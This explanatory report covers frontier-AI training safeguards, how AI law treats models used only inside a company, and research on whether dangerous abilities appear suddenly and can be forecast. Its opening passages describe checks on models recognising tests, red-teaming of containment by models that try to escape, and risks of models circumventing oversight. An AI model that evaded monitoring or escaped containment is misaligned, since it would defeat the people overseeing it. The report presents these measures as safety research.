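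The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the guidelines in more detail. They say developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block a run. Developers should also use checkpoints from the run to attack their own containment systems to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of what models do, and monitor the models live. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

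The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reported that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The veto gives internal critics more power, but everyone who holds it works for the company. Outsiders can find things that insiders miss. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reported in October that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

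OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as one of its new processes and divided a model's life into research, internal use and release, with a safety review required between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, to test the barriers.

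OpenAI introduced a compulsory evaluation before wider internal use of Astra, a model it thought might have critical abilities in cyber-offence. The political commitments of 2023 had not required a test at this point. But the evaluation measures alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, which Shevlane and colleagues had treated as a separate question from what a model is able to do. A model that behaves as intended could still be very useful to someone who stole it.

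These procedures exist alongside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on specific risks and clearer guidance on how it evaluates them. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about moving a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

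Google DeepMind also reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach its critical thresholds. In September 2025 it extended this practice to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research and development.

### What the law requires

Companies can rewrite their voluntary policies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. Governments have started to add legal duties. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet them.

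Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how these rules treat internal use. The table summarises their reading of the rules as they stood in January 2026. New York has since finalised its text, so details of the RAISE Act may differ.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Yes, with the same undefined terms, and only within New York's reach | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
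| Regular duties | Quarterly summaries on internal use, yearly review of the company's own framework | The same | New assessment when a model's capabilities change materially |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents throughout the model's life |
| What regulators receive | Confidential risk summaries, without the test data | The same | Mainly a high-level framework for internal systems, a detailed report for models on the market |

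Neither American law requires companies to test at set points during a training run. The EU's code comes closest. A company that signs it must schedule lighter evaluations during a model's life, but chooses the trigger points itself and may define them by time, training computation or stage of development.

Kwon and Casper found that each set of rules leaves some doubt about which internal systems it covers. The California and New York laws don't define "extensively", so a company could argue that they don't cover a powerful model used by a small research team. The EU exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but research is hard to separate from ordinary work at an AI research company.

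They also found that the rules suit products that change at distinct moments, such as when a new version launches. An internal system has no customers who need a stable version, so staff can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to other systems, and a quarterly summary may describe a system that has since changed. Under the EU rules, the company decides which changes are material enough to require a new assessment.

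The same objection applies to the companies' own test schedules. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may call on other models, change the code they depend on and launch training runs. They argue that no single checkpoint, whether a filter, a review or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk. A fourfold interval measures only one model's growth, so it would miss changes in what that model can reach. The three-month rule could have caught some of these changes, such as new tools.

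The hardest gap to close is regulators' lack of information. When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine it. Outsiders can't examine a model that is only used internally, so regulators depend on what the company tells them. New York's register lists developers but not their internal systems, and neither state can independently check the summaries it receives. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal use but can compel companies to provide it only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit trial protocols to the regulator before they begin testing.

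A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request a company's code, data and model weights. But regulators could enforce it only after the company had released the system, and they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper's analysis shows what could escape these rules, but it does not show that any company has used the gaps.

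The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI's practices match SB 53 and the EU code, gives some idea of how far a company thinks the new duties extend. Its risk assessments apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where they cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight. On that wording, they do not cover the theft of an unreleased model or its misuse by staff. OpenAI keeps its broader commitments in the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that the company says go beyond current legal requirements.

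## Do sharp jumps survive better measurement?

Testing a model at intervals during training works only if the model changes little between tests. The 2023 dispute did not settle whether models change that gradually, because both sides mostly compared finished models. Wei and colleagues plotted the final scores of models of different sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models of the same kind. The objection to testing only before release, however, concerns a single model that becomes dangerous during training.

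A jump between model sizes can occur without a jump during training, and vice versa. In an invented example, models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters finish training with scores of 0, 0 and 80. A graph of these scores against model size shows a jump, but the largest model may have gained 0.8 points on every day of a 100-day run, and a company that tested it every ten days would have seen 8, then 16, then 24. Alternatively, all three models might finish at 80 and show no jump on the graph, although each learned the ability overnight at some point in its run.

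A jump between finished models matters most to a company that is planning a training run and has only smaller models to learn from, while a jump within a run matters to a company that tests checkpoints. The company testing checkpoints can measure more closely, because saving another checkpoint is much cheaper than training another model of intermediate size.

The choice of axes also affects how sharp a gain looks. Hong and Hong (2025) point out in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that earlier work plotted its jumps on a logarithmic scale of computation, where each tenfold increase has the same width. GPT-3's score on three-digit sums rose from 8% to 80% over a 14-fold increase in computation, which looks steep on such a scale. If a single 100-day run followed the same curve, the rise would last from day 7 to day 100.

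Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs can make sharp jumps look gradual. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Leonardo Berti and colleagues object that the graph of GPT-3's arithmetic on the enlarged test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to almost 100% looks like steady progress.

### Induction heads and grokking

By 2022 researchers had found two abrupt changes within a single training run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally.

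Olsson and colleagues found a sharp jump in language models during training. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it, so after "A B C A B" the model predicts C. Early in training, the models relied on how common each token was and gained nothing from the first "A B". Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the models began to predict C.

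The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th, which shows how much a model benefits from the extra context. This score changed abruptly in the same window, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the abrupt change, because the score is a difference between two losses.

The window covers one doubling of training, so a company that tested at every doubling could have run one test just before the change and the next just after it. But 5 billion tokens is only 0.2% of the 2.5 trillion that researchers later used to train a 32-billion-parameter model. If induction heads form at a similar point in large models, they form when the model can still do almost nothing.

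The second change is grokking, which Power and colleagues found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. The networks soon got their training examples right but did little better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the method that one such network had learned and measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. The method had developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was flat, and that accuracy rose sharply once the method was complete and the network discarded its memorised answers.

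Grokking therefore shows that a sudden change in behaviour can follow gradual internal change. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because in the usual experiments a network goes over a small dataset many times, whereas a language model sees most of its training text once. Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking on questions that require combining several real-world facts, which brings the experiments closer to the language-model case. But Barez and colleagues find no study showing that the quantitative results apply directly to large-scale pre-training.

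### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI studied both kinds of jump together. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and gave each checkpoint 12 tests. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

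They then plotted the scores against each model's pre-training loss instead of its size or the computation used to train it. The points from all three models fell on the same curve. A half-trained large model performed like a more fully trained small one with the same loss, so a jump between models and a jump within a training run appear as the same jump when plotted against loss.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Two of these four were exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two were sets of math word problems. The researchers suspected that difficulty explained the split. Like the two exams, the reading test RACE uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples, but it supplies the passage that contains the answer, and scores on it rose from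 the start.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability a model gave the correct option and the Brier score, to test whether the scoring had created the flat stretch. The trends in the original score and both new ones changed at the same loss. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, as one would expect if the sceptics were right, but the researchers showed that this early improvement did not reflect learning.

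A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident, which may also have happened with LaMDA. Du and colleagues computed the score by adding up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. They took this as the chance level, and the models beat it only after their loss fell below the threshold.

They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. On four tasks, they calculated the Brier score that pure guessing would earn, and only the largest model beat it. This weakens one of the sceptics' main examples, although the calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score.

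Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In symbols, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. A scaling law for the loss then gives the model size at which the ability appears. If models of size N, all trained on the same amount of text, have a loss of L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, they cross the threshold at

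N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose α is 0.25 and the threshold is estimated to be 0.5 above L∞, the lowest loss any model could reach. The ability should then appear at 16 times N₀. If the gap is actually 0.45, the ability appears at about 24 times N₀. Overestimating the gap by about 11% therefore makes the predicted model size about a third too low.

For a company that tests checkpoints, the shape of the curve matters more than whether it counts as "emergent". Scores in this experiment reached a turning point and then rose gradually, so a developer who tested often would have seen the early part of the rise. Du and colleagues had 58 checkpoints in the 32-billion-parameter run. A company that tested only each time computation doubled would have run about six tests over the same stretch and might have missed the turning point.

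The researchers tried smooth measures only on the two multiple-choice exams, so they did not test the sceptics' argument where it is strongest, on word problems. These take several steps and earn credit only for a correct final answer, so Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation could still explain why those scores stayed flat. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning threshold. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models that predicted text equally well but had dramatically different abilities when the data changed.

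### Changes that the average hides

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in the loss itself, using a new method called POLCA, which Barez and colleagues describe. POLCA tracks the loss on each example across training checkpoints. Training changes a model's weights mainly along a few directions, and POLCA splits each change in an example's loss into the part that each direction contributed. It then groups the examples whose losses followed similar paths. The groups corresponded to concepts that the model had learned abruptly at identifiable moments, though the average loss showed no sign of this at those moments.

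This result is evidence against the idea that jumps are only a product of scoring, because the loss on one example is a smooth measure. It also fits Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills. Chang and colleagues (2024) followed the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs and found sudden rises and falls at consistent points across runs, which suggests that such changes are more than noise.

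Neither study found that a whole ability, such as passing an exam, appeared suddenly. Learning one concept suddenly may matter very little, and thousands of such jumps at different times can add up to gradual progress on anything a company would test.

Hong and Hong claim to have seen a wider reorganisation in a much smaller model. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on about a million characters of Shakespeare, five times with different random starting points. At each checkpoint the model wrote 30,000 characters, and they counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Midway through the 600 epochs (passes through the data), the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. A statistic that compares the spacing of correct words with random spacing changed sharply between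 epochs 230 and 250, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

The sceptics' objection still partly applies to Hong and Hong's measures. They present these measures as continuous and so exempt, but each one depends on an all-or-nothing judgement of whether a word is correct. Since the loss fell smoothly, this experiment fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account at least as well as the rival one. The change was also less sudden than it sounds, because the number of different correct words grew at an increasing rate until about epoch 400.

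### Jumps between finished models

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that models below a certain size learned almost nothing from part of their training data. The researchers mixed ordinary web text with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They trained models of different sizes on the mixture and asked them to complete sentences about these people. Because the facts were invented, the models could have learned them only from the biographies.

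They first trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on text that was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% biographies. At each share, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew, then climbed quickly to over 60% once they passed a certain size. A larger share of biographies lowered that size. The researchers also trained 410-million-parameter models on a larger set of biographies and varied the share. Models whose text was up to 30% biographies recalled almost none of the facts, while the model with 40% got 80% of them right.

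Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues gave a 70-million-parameter model 16 times as much text, in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and it still remembered almost none of the biographies. They found similar thresholds on a reasoning task that involved calculating the slope of a line between two points.

These scores gave credit only for exactly correct answers. However, Gu and colleagues report the same transitions in a smooth measure, the loss on text the models had not trained on. Berti and colleagues count this as evidence against the idea that scoring alone explains the jumps.

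The researchers explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Training pushes the model to use its capacity wherever it reduces the total loss most. At first that is web text, which makes up most of the data, but each further unit of capacity spent there brings a smaller gain. Suppose the gain from adding to the M units already spent on web text is 8/M, and the gain from a unit spent on biographies is always 0.1. Web text is the better use until M reaches 80, so a model with 70 units learns no biographies. If storing all the biographies takes 20 units, a model with 100 units learns them all, though it is less than half again as large. If the biographies are common enough to double the gain from learning them, the threshold drops to 40 units.

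Here the jump comes from a smooth process, as it does in Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation, but the knowledge really is absent below the threshold, so partial credit would not reveal any. Gu and colleagues conclude that testing small models on a narrow subject may provide little or no information about larger ones. They also found that the thresholds follow a regular pattern, so jumps of this kind may be predictable.

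Their result also exposes a weakness in testing schedules based on effective compute. A company could train a new model with the same size and amount of computation as its old one, but on text with more material about one subject, and the new model could have knowledge that the old one lacked entirely. A schedule that requires a test after each twofold or fourfold increase in computation would not require one in this case.

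### The luck of a single run

Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute jumps to chance differences between training runs. A number called the seed fixes a run's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. According to Berti and colleagues, the team trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on counting and on addition with the digits reversed, changing only the seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not.

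As the models grew, the share of runs that succeeded and the average accuracy of the successful runs both rose smoothly, but the most common result changed abruptly. For example, if a successful run scores 80, a failed run scores 0, and 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes, the average scores are 8, 24, 48 and 72. A developer who trains only one model of each size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing scores of 0, 0, 80 and 80, which would look like a sudden new ability.

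To see whether this also happens with natural language, the team took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset part of each to random values. They then continued training 80 copies on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the results again fell into separate groups. The groups appeared in the loss per token as well as in the accuracy, and a statistical test put the chance of a single group producing such a pattern below one in a thousand.

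If the same holds for the largest models, companies have a problem that better scoring cannot solve, because they train each such model only once. A smaller model might lack a dangerous ability only by chance, and retraining a model that had passed its tests could produce one that would fail them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites related evidence that changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can alter a network as much as replacing every starting weight.

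Other work suggests the largest models may be less variable. According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training whatever the seed, although some runs differed substantially. Zhao and colleagues' language models also had part of their weights removed before training on an unusually large share of exam questions, which could have made their outcomes less stable than in an ordinary run.

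Sun and Wang (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger collection of models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed public results for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. On all 12 tests, scores changed continuously with model size, without a sharp transition. But the curves rose and fell in waves, and further gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones.

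Pooling thousands of models can hide jumps. If every developer's models acquire an ability suddenly, but at sizes that differ between developers, the pooled curve will rise gradually. Sun and Wang's result is good evidence that there is no single size at which all language models acquire these abilities, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular company's next model will jump.

### Whether a curve can settle the question

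Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think the debate about curves misses the point. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they apply the standards of complexity science, the study of how large systems behave in ways their parts do not. Berti and colleagues set out their case in detail.

In physics, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole system is enough to predict its behaviour. An engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without knowing where any molecule is. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would want an internal mechanism that explains the ability without reference to individual weights. Neither a smooth nor a sharp rise in test scores can show whether such a mechanism exists.

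They set a particularly high standard for calling a language model's abilities emergent. A gas has simple parts that follow simple rules, so any complex structure must have come from their interaction. But a language model has trained on an enormous amount of complex human writing, and an impressive ability may reflect what that writing contained. Without evidence of a mechanism, calling an ability emergent may only mean that it surprised observers.

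Induction heads come close to meeting the standard. Olsson and colleagues knew what the mechanism did and changed their models' design so that it could form more easily. Single-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. Grokking also has a known mechanism. Berti and colleagues write that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested in this way.

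Havlík agrees that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, but he concludes that neural networks do have emergent abilities, because those abilities come from the cooperation of simple parts. He argues that neural networks belong with the complex systems of physics, chemistry and biology. His case rests largely on this analogy, which Krakauer and colleagues would not accept as enough.

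The definition of emergence matters less for testing policy than for science. A company that needs to know whether its model will be able to write working exploits next month has the same problem whether or not the ability would count as emergent in physics. Looking for a mechanism is still useful in practice, because in grokking and in some language models the internal structure formed before the behaviour changed. Someone who knew what to look for could have had a warning that was missing from the test scores. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have nearly always found these signs afterwards, by working backwards from a finished model.

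### From small models to dangerous capabilities

The table groups the main experiments since 2023 by type of comparison. The last column gives the result under a smooth measure, or under ordinary scores where the researchers used only those.

| Study | Kind of jump | Largest model | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Within a run and between models | 32 billion parameters | Exams, general knowledge, mathematics | Corner remained on two exams |
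| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Within a run | Not compared by size | Predict text | Abrupt changes on groups of examples |
| Hong and Hong | Within a run | 3.6 million | Write words | Loss smooth, word counts abrupt |
| Gu and colleagues | Between models | 6.9 billion | Recall invented facts, calculate slopes | Jump remained in the loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | Between models and between seeds | 1.5 billion | Count, add, answer exam questions | Separate groups remained |
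| Sun and Wang | Between models | Thousands of public models | 12 public tests | No sharp jump in ordinary scores |

None of the models these researchers trained is close in size to GPT-3, let alone the largest models of 2026. Du and colleagues, who trained the biggest, warn that nobody can be sure further thresholds exist at larger scales. The studies that followed a model through training covered pre-training or something like it, but companies now develop many of a model's skills with reinforcement learning. Abilities could appear more suddenly or more gradually at that stage than these experiments suggest.

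Gu and colleagues' explanation is the most likely to hold for larger models, because it depends on limited capacity, not on a particular model size. Larger models have spare capacity for rarer material, so a large model could learn a specialised subject that smaller models trained on the same data showed no sign of knowing. Some dangerous knowledge is rare and specialised in this way. According to Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and showed that filtering could remove knowledge they used as a proxy for biological hazards. The experiment confirms that such knowledge depends on the training data, but it did not test for a threshold.

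The comparison has limits. Biographies made up at least a tenth of the text in Gu and colleagues' main experiments, but Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training data of OLMo 2, a recent family of open models. Remembering where someone was born is also much easier than planning an attack, which requires combining knowledge with many practical steps. Programming, which matters most for cyber-offence, is common in training data, so this explanation gives less reason to expect a sudden gain there.

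Barez and colleagues conclude that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model if a small increase in training can produce a new ability. Du and colleagues' results suggest that such tests offer more assurance for broad abilities, whose scores rose gradually once they began to improve, than for narrow ones. A dangerous capability may require many narrow skills, in which case testing the skills separately could give warning even if the model learned each one suddenly.

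## Can dangerous abilities be forecast from one test to the next?

A company that tests its model at intervals can manage abrupt changes in ability if it can predict when they will happen. Water boils abruptly, for example, but anyone with a thermometer and a clock can estimate when it will boil. A company that has not plotted its test results gets no warning even when an ability improves smoothly.

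A forecaster has to choose a measure while the scores that matter are still near zero, extrapolate it to a model nobody has trained yet, and use the result to predict something people care about, such as whether the model could break into a company's network. Any of these steps can go wrong even if every curve is smooth. The best evidence on whether forecasting works is therefore how well people have predicted the abilities of models that weren't used to make the forecast.

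### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI set an early standard in 2023 with its forecasts of GPT-4's loss and of its score on short programming problems. The second forecast needed a quantity that changes regularly with scale. OpenAI used the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The average of its logarithm over many problems followed a power law:

−average log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

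Here C is the training computation, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to small models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model solves a typical problem once in ten attempts and k is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 2.3. A thousand times more computation divides it by about four, to 0.58, which corresponds to a pass rate of 56%. OpenAI extrapolated at least that far, since the models it fitted had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

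The method works only where small models sometimes succeed, so it requires many attempts when successes are rare. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100,000 attempts, evaluators need several hundred thousand attempts to measure the rate at all. Running that many is practical when the task is to write a ten-line program, but not when each attempt takes hours.

On the Hindsight Neglect task, a curve of performance against scale, fitted to the models before GPT-4, would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did. OpenAI said it would register predictions for various abilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Registering a forecast in advance matters because someone who already knows the result can usually find a curve that fits it.

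### Why one question is harder to predict than a whole exam

A year after the paper on scoring, its first author, Schaeffer, worked with Schoelkopf and other colleagues to study why loss is easy to predict and exam results are not (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores and the computation used to train them. A correlation of 1 means that the score always rises with computation, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

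The first measure was the probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. By this measure, about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when questions were scored by how much probability the correct option had compared with the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

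To predict whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model doubles the probability of the correct one from 2% to 4%. If the probability of the wrong option rises from 1% to 6%, the correct option's share of their combined probability falls from 67% to 40%, and the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right.

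The Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results in 2023, but it did not make the questions any easier to predict. A smooth metric is therefore not always a good basis for a forecast.

These results are about single questions, and errors partly cancel out across many questions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite other researchers who found clearer trends when they averaged dozens of tests. Such averages help forecast how good the next model will be in general, but they are less useful for forecasting a specific dangerous ability.

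### Predicting strong models from weak ones

The most encouraging results come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A company usually trains only three to five sizes of a model, too few to show clearly how scores change with size. The researchers instead collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

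Three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a model's overall ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The researchers then assumed that the odds of success on some harder task depend on these three numbers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · S + a

Here p is the success rate, S holds the model's three ability scores, and b and a are constants fitted to weaker models. If S were a single number and each extra unit added 1 to the left-hand side, a model that started at a 1% success rate would rise to 3%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60% with successive units. Someone who had seen the first three values could forecast the rest, although a graph of the success rates would seem to show a sudden take-off. But the forecast is sensitive to the size of each step. If each unit really added 1.3, the last value would be 87%.

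Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They tried it on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate and often included the point where scores began to rise sharply, even though they were based only on models that did slightly better than guessing. Predictions based on training computation were much worse, because different developers get different results from the same amount of computation. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks from the results of clearly weaker models.

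The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data, though four months is a short time.

The formula needs the new model's own scores on the standard tests. A company could run those cheap tests on a checkpoint and use the scores to predict the result of an expensive one, which would make frequent testing more affordable. To look further ahead, it would also have to predict the cheap scores. Within a model family these rose regularly with computation, so a company could do this for its own models. Outsiders often cannot, because companies no longer disclose the computation behind most leading models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which covers a set of hacking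 challenges called Cybench, therefore uses a model's release date to predict its rating in a public chat comparison, then uses the rating to predict its test score.

Later work comes closer to the forecasts a testing schedule needs. Barez and colleagues describe research by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on the task they wanted to forecast. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in less capable models than usual, and the researchers used this pattern to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Anthropic's first test schedule also used a fourfold interval.

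*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests methods for forecasting new models' abilities six months ahead. One method, which compares models in pairs, mostly worked for more capable models, but it underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. These models write out long chains of thought before answering, and older models had shown little sign of what this new approach would add. For coding and hacking, the researchers could check their forecasts only from late 2025 onward, because earlier models had too few results on those tests.

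None of these methods measures how much a test score matters in the world. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a weighted sum of a model's public test scores to predict how much the model would help people do harm. Researchers would fit the weights to trials with human participants, then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted help was too high. Such trials take months, so researchers would have few of them to fit the weights to. The predictions would be least reliable for models stronger than any already studied.

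### Forecasting rare behaviour

A release test can also miss a danger because evaluators may try only a few thousand questions, while the public sends billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict what a model will do across many more queries than anyone has tested, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

One forecasting method is to estimate the chance that each test query would bring out the behaviour, including queries that have not yet done so, and then extrapolate from the ten highest chances to larger sets of queries. The logarithm of the highest chance in a set shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the set grows tenfold.

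Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a harmful answer one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 gets one, one time in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100,000 will get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. Evaluators who stopped at 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers.

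Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts were that close and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time.

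The forecast applies only to wider use of the same model, not to the next model or checkpoint. It also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that attackers don't adapt after a refusal. Within those limits, it makes a release test more informative, but it does not help a company decide whether to continue a training run.

### Warning signs inside a model

Researchers have mostly found the internal signs of a coming ability only after the ability appeared. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to use one of these signs to predict that a model would learn to copy repeated patterns with induction heads. Before these heads form, a model develops a simpler component that attends to the previous token, and Howe used this component as a warning sign.

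One researcher trained 30 small models with identical settings and different random seeds. An alarm predicted when each model would learn to copy, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new runs. It was right for 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language. Next he tried to make it fail by designing a language in which the simpler component was useful for another reason. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the copying ability could not form. The false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign in the model's behaviour at the same moment.

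Over 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. For an ability that emerges on day 60 of a run, the warning would come around day 51, leaving nine days, which would be enough to tighten security or pause. But the models had only two layers, and the method depends on knowing in advance which component comes first. Researchers know this for induction heads because they spent years studying them. Nobody has shown a comparable precursor for an ability such as writing exploits, and Howe does not claim that his results extend to the largest models.

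### Broad trends and narrow ones

The longest-running forecasts extend a line through the scores of successive leading models. This line has been steadier for broader measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index, and in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* it estimates that the best score rises by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend would have predicted about 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 that month.

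Epoch found that even this trend has sped up, with growth since April 2024 about 90% faster than before. A forecast that extended the old trend from that date would have been about 7 points too low for each year that followed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds a similar broad measure on a different scale, estimates growth at 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. It also raises the possibility that the trend changed after October 2024, a period in which every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

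Narrower measures have been much harder to extrapolate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026).

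The two estimates lead to different forecasts. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. From there, a doubling time of 8 months would give 45 minutes after a year, and one of 4.7 months would give 94. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

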